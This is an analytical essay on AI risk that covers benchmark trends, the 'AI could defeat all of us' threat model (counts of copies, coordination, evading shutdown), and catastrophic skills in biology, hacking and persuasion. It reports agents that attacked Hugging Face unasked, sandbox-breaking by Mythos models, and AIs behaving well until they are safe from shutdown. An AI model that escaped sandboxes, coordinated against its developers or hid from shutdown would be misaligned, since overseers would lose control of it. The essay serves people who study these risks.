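Recent data seem to support both sides. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch fitted the line to record-setting models released up to June 2026. Extending the line to 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, gives a score of 165.3. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166.

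On the test ARC-AGI-3, the same model looks like a leap. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the organisation ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under comparable conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a "step-function change".

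Both results can be true, because steady growth in ability often produces a sudden rise in a test score. Epoch uses a standard formula for this in its index of mathematical ability:

`P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))`

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a is 1 and ability rises by one unit a month. The model answers correctly 0.7 per cent of the time five months before its ability matches the question's difficulty, 12 per cent two months before, and 88 per cent two months after. Nearly all the visible progress happens within a few months, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

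The ARC-AGI-3 scores roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8 per cent according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, between the 0.5 per cent in March and Astra's 62.7 per cent. The odds rose about 17-fold in the first step and about 20-fold in the second, so the second step was only slightly larger by this measure, although it looks much more dramatic in percentage points. The comparison is approximate because the test also rewards players for using few actions.

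Some gains on the test came without a new model. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what earlier reasoning the model can still use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed long sessions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent using a harness with similar features. Many news reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the gap reflects both a better model and a better harness.

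The index looks smooth partly because it combines many tests, so a leap on one of them has only a small effect on the total. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Still, Epoch found a one-off jump in the index when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch's line for these models starts almost five points above its line for earlier ones. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace of 6 points a year, and progress after it was two to three times as fast. The jump is tiny compared with the step from apes to humans.

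A smoothly rising score can also hide a sudden change in what AI is useful for. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will almost never succeed. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Whether its ability has jumped depends on whether one counts correct steps or completed jobs.

Neither result measures danger. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. A high index score doesn't guarantee competence at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that lead the index. But a smooth curve isn't reassuring, because Astra was within a point of Epoch's line and was also the first model that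 OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyberattack.

### Telling the two routes apart

The September 2024 jump is probably the clearest recent example of progress without self-improvement, because AI contributed little to AI research then. Another such example will be hard to find now that AI helps with most AI research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, is the company's first public release at its High level for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

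The pace of progress gives some evidence of how much this help matters. If AI's contribution were already driving progress, the index should have risen faster as that contribution grew. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, yet Astra's score was almost exactly on the earlier trend line. This suggests that people and computing power still largely determine the pace. However, ideas get harder to find, so progress might have slowed without AI's help, and offsetting that slowdown would also produce a straight line. New methods also take months to reach a finished model, so the effect of this year's automation may not have appeared yet.

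Suppose an AI agent finds the missing component that gives models a reliable long-term memory, and the next model is far more capable. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the jump comes from the component and would have been just as large if a graduate student had found it. Self-improvement would affect when the discovery is made and whether the new model soon makes another.

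## Could AI no more capable than people defeat them?

AI might never far surpass people. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 review of estimates of how many human-level systems could exist, gives several reasons why progress might stall for years at about human level. Today's methods could stop working, governments could impose a pause, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. AI might still be dangerous without reaching superintelligence, because software is easy to copy and a world with one human-level AI could soon have a great many.

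The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs without superintelligence could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. His argument has four steps.

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
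3. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could find ways to run on less computing power. This might bring their number into the billions.
4. If that many systems, each as skilled as a well-paid scientist or engineer, worked together against people, they could gather enough resources to defeat them.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI kills, enslaves or forcibly contains everyone. He leaves aside why AI would attempt this, and asks readers to assume that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He concludes only that an attempt could succeed, so a separate argument is needed for how likely an attempt is.

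### Counting the copies

The second step rests on a simple division:

`copies = training compute ÷ (running cost per second × seconds in a year)`

Karnofsky measures compute in arithmetic operations. He assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. He adapted these figures from a report in which Cotra estimated the compute needed for human-level AI, partly by comparing computers with the brain. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the same compute could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

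Nobody has trained a model on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest known training run at the time. If each copy needed the same compute to run, that much compute would support only about 160,000 copies, roughly the workforce of one large technology company.

| Training compute | Running cost per second | Copies for a year |
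|---|---|---|
| 10^30 (Karnofsky) | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | 16,000 |

Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036, and he notes that 10^30 is about ten times the compute Cotra's report expected to be available by then. *Counting AGIs* gives a higher estimate. It extends a projection by Epoch AI and finds that the largest feasible training run would pass 10^30 in 2034, with electricity as the main limit. If human-level AI arrives well before then, its training run will imply a much smaller population than the one Karnofsky described.

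The compute needed to run each copy is just as uncertain. The table's higher figure, 10^15, is the central estimate in Cotra's report, and Karnofsky chose a tenth of it. Larger models also tend to need more compute to run. Under a common rule for training language models, developers increase a model's size and its training data in the same proportion, so a model trained with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times as much to run each copy. A model trained with 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4 would need about 45 times as much compute per copy as Grok 4 does. If a copy at Grok 4's scale needed 10^14 operations a second, the larger budget would support about 7 million copies instead of 317 million.

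Better software could cancel out that increase. *Counting AGIs* reviews an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected running costs to stay roughly flat because developers had charged less for GPT-4 than they once did for the much weaker GPT-3. He estimated that the AI population could reach 100 million.

### The chips a company already owns

Karnofsky's calculation treats the compute from one training run as a fixed budget to spend over a year. But training usually takes about 100 days, and the chips can still be used afterwards. Chips that trained Grok 4 in 100 days could do 3.65 times as much work in a year, enough to run about 580,000 copies.

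A large AI company also has many more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models for customers, and that these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. That is 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, enough to run 2.4 copies by Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs. If OpenAI used its whole stock of chips this way, it could run about 4 million copies.

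Denain and colleagues prefer to count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and try two ways of converting this into human labour:

- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On this basis, GPT-5 was doing the work of about 80 million people.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

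Their combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. When they instead divide OpenAI's compute by the estimated needs of a human brain, they get only about 100,000. These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so they do not mean that it could replace that many employees.

In an October 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimated that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used the most capable models. With efficient open models, they could run billions.

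Li counts memory because an agent on a long task has to keep a lot of text available, which makes operations per second an incomplete measure. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by Epoch AI's estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects growth to slow. When it checked its method on a real model, one of the newest chips delivered about half the predicted output.

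Computers could probably run millions of human-level systems soon after the first one, and perhaps far more. Running hundreds of millions at a single company would require much more hardware than any company had in 2025, or models that need much less computation.

How fast the AIs think also matters. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario about the next few years, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. A million human-level copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

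### Many copies acting as one

A large population is much more dangerous if its members cooperate. Udell (2022), in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, argues that copies would be unusually good at working together. He imagines a colony of simulated human minds with identical values. These minds would have much less reason than human conspirators to worry that one of them has different goals and will betray the rest. They could also run fast and try out improvements on copies of themselves.

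Udell guesses that AI of roughly human level could kill everyone if it took control of its servers and ran many fast copies of itself. He adds that this might take much less compute than training a smarter successor, so the danger could come before self-improvement. If he is right, that is a problem for the popular AI safety plan of using human-level systems as a fairly safe source of help with alignment research, because the plan would also require running many fast copies.

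A commenter on Udell's post objects that he isn't really describing human-level AI, because a system equivalent to all of humanity with perfect coordination is "literally a superintelligence". Another objection in the discussion is that somebody will probably train a human-level AI before computers can run it at a decent speed. The first ones might be fifty times slower than a person, in which case a million copies would do only as much thinking as 20,000 people.

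The objection to the label "human-level" seems right, because the term describes each copy and can mislead people about the group. But a misleading label doesn't make the group less dangerous. A government that banned any single system from exceeding human ability would still have to decide how many human-level systems a company could run and how closely they could work together.

Whether a large group would amount to a superintelligence depends on how much each extra copy adds. Ramez Naam doubts that it would add much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that larger groups finish many problems sooner but gain much less on harder ones.

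Naam explains the difference with an exponent that works like λ in the growth equation: the lower it is, the less each extra agent adds. At 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger groups shows even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same gain as the last or a smaller one. He admits that he has less experimental data than he would like.

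The most striking recent case is hard to interpret for this reason. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, that many tokens would correspond to between 65 and 650 years of one person's work, though the newer model may use its tokens very differently. The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one problem without descending into chaos, but not how much worse a hundred of them would have done.

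Naam's evidence counts most against scenarios in which the copies need a deep scientific insight, such as the principle behind a new weapon. Other parts of a takeover would be easier to divide among the copies. Deceiving a million people, for example, is largely a million separate jobs, and Naam accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when jobs are independent.

### Would the copies have the same aims?

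Copies of a model have the same training, but they don't necessarily want the same outcome. For example, two copies working for opposite sides in a lawsuit might each aim to win. Their values are identical in one sense, since each would behave like the other in its position, but they are still opponents. Udell's argument is strongest if the copies care about the state of the world, regardless of who brings it about. If each cares about its own task or its own survival, they could compete as people do.

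Even copies with a common aim could disagree about the facts. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, describes a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard in which groups of AI agents played a game. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on which country it belonged to. Groups of about 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's mistakes. The larger groups failed to coordinate even though their agents all had the same goal. This is a single toy problem, though, and a group with a better way to share evidence might avoid the split.

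There is also evidence that agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes, as about 1,200 of OpenAI's did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That episode was brief and centred on a test, and sustaining a conspiracy for months while doing ordinary work for people would be much harder. The systems might also have no motive to try. Evolution rewarded some of our ancestors for pursuing power over others, but AI training may not do the same, as another reply to Udell points out.

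### Would other AI systems oppose them?

If several companies and governments have human-level AI, the systems that remain loyal could defend people against the ones that don't. Karnofsky accepts that this objection refutes many horror stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another, because the outcome then depends only on the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity.

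Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A rebellion by the copies of one company's model would therefore start with a minority of that compute, and everyone else could use the rest against it. To outnumber their opponents, the copies would need allies among other developers' systems.

AIs trying to defeat people might find allies among other companies' systems. Companies train their models in similar ways and on much the same text, so a flaw in one company's systems could appear in its competitors'. A rival might also copy a successful model. But systems with similar flaws don't necessarily share a goal, and two AI populations that each wanted control of the same resources would have as much reason to fight each other as to fight people.

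International rivalry makes the defence less dependable. The United States and China would both see a large human-level AI workforce as a military asset, and either might hesitate to shut down its own systems while the other's were running. Each government's AI could be busy defending it against the other when a rebellion began.

### Could people switch them off?

Every copy of an AI runs on a physical computer, which people can disconnect. Karnofsky agrees that this would hinder hostile AI systems, but he doesn't expect it to stop them. He suggests that they would behave well until they had somewhere safe from shutdown, which they might get with help from human allies or by hiding their activity on their developer's own machines. He thinks warning signs might not help, and compares the situation to revolutions, in which people can go from apparent peace to open fighting very quickly once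 they see a chance to win together.

A small population of AIs is easier to hide than a large one. At 2.4 copies per H100, a million copies would need over 400,000 of these chips. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Its power capacity is about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Nobody could hide a building like that, and 317 million copies would fill almost 190 of them. Better chips and more efficient models would reduce the number of chips needed, but a hidden base would probably still hold only a small fraction of the population that makes Karnofsky's argument so alarming.

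A population of AI copies that does useful work has less need to hide. If thousands of businesses and hospitals relied on the copies, switching them all off would be very disruptive, and the people in charge might not agree that it was necessary. Governments might also build protected sites for military AI, with their own power supplies and staff trained to keep outsiders away. Such a site would have most of what a rebellious AI would need in a base.

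Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger. If human-level AI used only a tiny part of the world's computers, the rest would be a hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power available to any system that escaped and could buy or steal access.

### Can AI keep its own industry running?

Karnofsky answers the objection that AI has no body by saying it could pay or persuade people to act for it, or operate robots remotely. This is plausible for particular tasks, but the last two steps of his argument require the AI copies to turn their thinking into enormous wealth and then into enough resources to defeat humanity. Much of that work is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A new drug needs clinical trials, a factory needs machinery, and even a company with a million brilliant new employees would have to work out what each should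 do.

AI also depends on an industry that people run. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three milestones for measuring this dependence in any part of the economy:

- **Adequacy.** Machines can keep producing something without any people, however badly.
- **Parity.** Removing the AI would slow production more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would speed production up.

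Farming has not reached even the first of these. Modern farms would produce far less without tractors, but they would soon produce nothing if nobody could do any farm work.

Cotra doubts that AI is adequate even at AI research. If agents replaced all the human researchers, she thinks they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be astonished to learn otherwise. She expects AI to become adequate at this research within a couple of years. Her harder test is AI production, which covers the chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories and the power plants. To pass it, AI would need robots as well as knowledge. Denain and Rivière (2026) observe in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robots are physical objects, so nobody can copy them like software.

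Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks that a population of AI systems able to survive and grow without people is plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never exist. Cotra and Lee discuss the shortcomings of today's humanoid robots and the tacit knowledge that experienced workers rarely write down in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* A technician who knows by feel when a machine is about to fail may never have described the signs, so no model could have learned them from text.

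Until AI production is adequate, AI systems that killed everyone would eventually die out themselves, as their chips and power plants broke down. This gives any AI that values its own future a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it offers no protection from an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Adequate production is also easier to reach than it sounds, because with no human opponents left, the surviving systems could rebuild very slowly, as long as they made replacements before the old equipment wore out.

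If an AI population still needed human labour, people would have some bargaining power too, since workers at power plants and chip factories could refuse to cooperate. But they would have to know whom they were working for and be free to stop. The AIs could keep people working through pay, deception or threats, and Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement.

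## Could systems with only a few dangerous skills cause a catastrophe?

An AI might cause a catastrophe long before it matches people at most kinds of work, and without running as a million copies. If Sotala is right about crucial capabilities, it only has to be good enough at one of them. The skills with the most evidence behind them are biology, cyberattack and persuasion.

Two kinds of AI could have such a skill and still be far from superintelligent:

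- A single-purpose tool does one job. A biological design model, for example, learns from DNA or protein data and proposes new sequences, but it can't plan an attack.
- A general model can do many jobs unevenly. It may be an expert in one dangerous field and still make elementary mistakes in others.

Either kind of system could do harm because a person directs it to, or because it does something nobody asked for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the first misuse and the second misalignment. Misuse and misalignment need different safeguards. A company can reduce misuse by refusing dangerous requests and checking its customers' identities, but neither measure would stop one of its own agents from attacking a hospital unasked.

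So far, dangerous skill has appeared mostly in general models. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the same underlying model also finished a black hole calculation that physicists had given up on. A government that regulated only specialised attack software would miss a model like this.

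### Catastrophes that need no takeoff

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by whose actions cause them. Their lowest level of power is narrow AI, which cannot improve itself, so disasters at this level could happen before any takeoff. The causes they consider include these:

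- Somebody makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong command to an army of robots.
- Somebody intends mass murder and uses AI to help create a pathogen.
- Somebody knowingly accepts a small risk of disaster for personal gain, for instance by adopting an untested system early.
- The AI takes no action of its own but speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction.

Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, a much higher threshold than Sotala's ten million deaths. They doubt that a computer virus with some narrow AI would cause a catastrophe on that scale by attacking one kind of target. Many such viruses at once might, or a single virus that could adapt itself to nearly every computer.

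The pace of progress matters in their account even though the AI never improves itself. If such viruses improve gradually, antivirus companies can prepare, and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either.

They also think narrow AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by helping a country develop better weapons or by strengthening the secret service of a nuclear power that already has an army and plenty of money. They expect this advantage to be weaker than a superintelligence's, and using it might require a war. Most of the power in these cases comes from what the owner already had, so even a modest AI could make a large difference to a powerful owner willing to misuse it.

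Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probability of each scenario to future work. Most of the relevant evidence is newer than their paper and varies a lot between fields.

### Biology and the untrained attacker

A contagious pathogen spreads on its own, so a small group could in principle start a pandemic. Such attacks have been extremely rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources to succeed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI could give that expertise to malicious people of average ability.

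Attackers who relied on an AI's expertise would need it to get them through a long series of difficult steps. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1 per cent chance. AI that made one step certain to work would only double that chance. AI that raised every step from 50 to 70 per cent would increase it about tenfold, to 8 per cent. This calculation is simplified because it treats the steps as independent and allows only one attempt.

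The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters.

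Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect in 2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

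A 1.4-fold gain at each of Olvera's seven steps would raise the chance of success from under 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The trial gives little sign that gains multiply like this, since the estimated improvement for the whole core sequence was only 1.3-fold. One possible reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every step.

AI might increase the danger less than it increases novices' success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

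### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The trial's result surprised people because AI does so well on written tests of the same skills. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on physical skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch somebody do the work. If a lack of these skills is the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot won't help much.

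The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio studied the participants' conversations and found that the models were often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could fix this even if nobody finds a new way to teach manual skill. So the more the trial's failures came from bad advice, the less its results apply to the models of late 2026.

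Novices also have trouble getting the best out of a model. On a difficult virology test described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Part of the gap between the novices and the models working alone may reflect newer models, but novices who can't recognise a wrong answer may also overrule the model when it is right.

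No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its new model with a rival model, but the participants only wrote plans, and the study was too small to produce statistically significant results. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### Biology and the expert

Governments and similarly well-resourced groups may be more dangerous users of AI than novices. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect these groups to gain less from AI in relative terms because they start with more skill. But a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, since they also have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

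Some trained people ask AI for help with worrying projects. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The announcement is evidence that such users exist, but it doesn't show that they intended to build a weapon or that Claude made much difference.

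Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. It applies the same CB-1 protections to a smaller model, Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Anthropic had also concluded that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than it had been for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

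Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, partly because of an exercise in which experts used the model on two research problems. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within its 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original its ideas were.

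These results fit a model that does research quickly but has poor judgment about which ideas will work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. In an outside review of the decision on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR raises a concern about Anthropic's dependence on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests are hard to repeat for every model release.

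Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares describe an experiment in which researchers used the specialised design models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked. Nobody has published a laboratory-confirmed human pathogen designed by AI. A virus would need much more than a working genome to cause a pandemic, including the ability to spread between people and get past the immune system.

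These tools are also harder to restrict than a company's chatbot. In the same review, 61.5 per cent of the tools that an earlier analysis classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone could download them. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability.

### Cyberattack

A cyberattack can kill by disabling something people need to stay alive. In the extreme case Turchin and Denkenberger describe, computer failures stop power generation, transport and food production, causing famine. To kill ten million people this way, an attacker would probably have to break into many systems and then keep engineers from restoring them, but most tests of AI measure only the ability to break in.

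AI is already good at carrying out multi-step cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tests AI on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the improvement could be due to chance. If every step were equally hard, those results would imply success rates of about 96 and 98 per cent per step. Long sequences are less of an obstacle in hacking than in a biology laboratory, because software can often repeat a failed step within seconds.

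Besides OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, the evidence includes Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software flaws. The model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security. A model may have read about some of these flaws during training, so the test probably overstates its ability to find new ones. A simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one if no security team is watching for intruders.

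The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more informative in one respect, because the target was a real company with real defences. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break into it, which shows that general models can use a dangerous skill unasked. Anthropic has had similar problems. In September it disclosed an incident that CBS News called the fourth of its kind. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and breaking into an AI company is very different from shutting down a country's food supply.

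More capable models aren't always more likely to misuse their skills. Anthropic tested several models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while the more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. This is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

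### Persuasion

Persuasion can cause mass harm only through what other people do. An AI might help start a war by influencing leaders or voters, or it might persuade its human supervisors to ignore a warning. It would have to reach the right people, hold their attention, and overcome whatever their colleagues and opponents told them.

The best evidence about AI's skill at persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people in Britain how much they agreed with a political policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

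| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in percentage points | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It did not significantly improve their results. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

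The AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

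The AI also had an advantage in an experiment with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

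This is strong evidence that AI can beat skilled people at a particular kind of text conversation, but weak evidence that it could cause a catastrophe by talking. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and spent around 14 minutes with the AI, which few strangers would do. Persuading someone to give away part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than persuading an officer to disobey orders. Persuasion may be more dangerous when combined with another skill, for example when a hacker needs an employee to open a message.

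### Defenders have AI too

The main objection is that AI also helps the people who prevent attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI this way, and cybersecurity provides good support for their view. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, saying his team has spent the year using successive Claude models to find and fix flaws. Each round left fewer and subtler flaws, although Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as its predecessor.

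AI companies can also give defenders better access than attackers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a check, while the widely available Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests. This works only while attackers lack an equally good model. Once defenders have found a flaw, a software company can send the repair to millions of computers almost for free. However, some hospitals and factories run old equipment that rarely gets updates.

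Nobody has a comparable fix for persuasion. Honest campaigners could also use AI to answer false claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were very poor at telling a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the truth may have little advantage. They also point out that if rival campaigns depend on the same models, the companies supplying those models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

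Biology is the field where attack is most likely to be easier than defence. Amodei considers biological weapons the greatest concern partly because they are so difficult to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). An attacker with one working pathogen could force defenders to protect billions of people from something they haven't seen before.

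Governments are trying to improve those odds. The United States has introduced new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, and Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will try to prevent misuse and will also use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. Checks on DNA orders are useful because they come when a digital design becomes a physical object. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn that many of these checks look for similarity to known threats, and AI can produce designs that don't resemble them.

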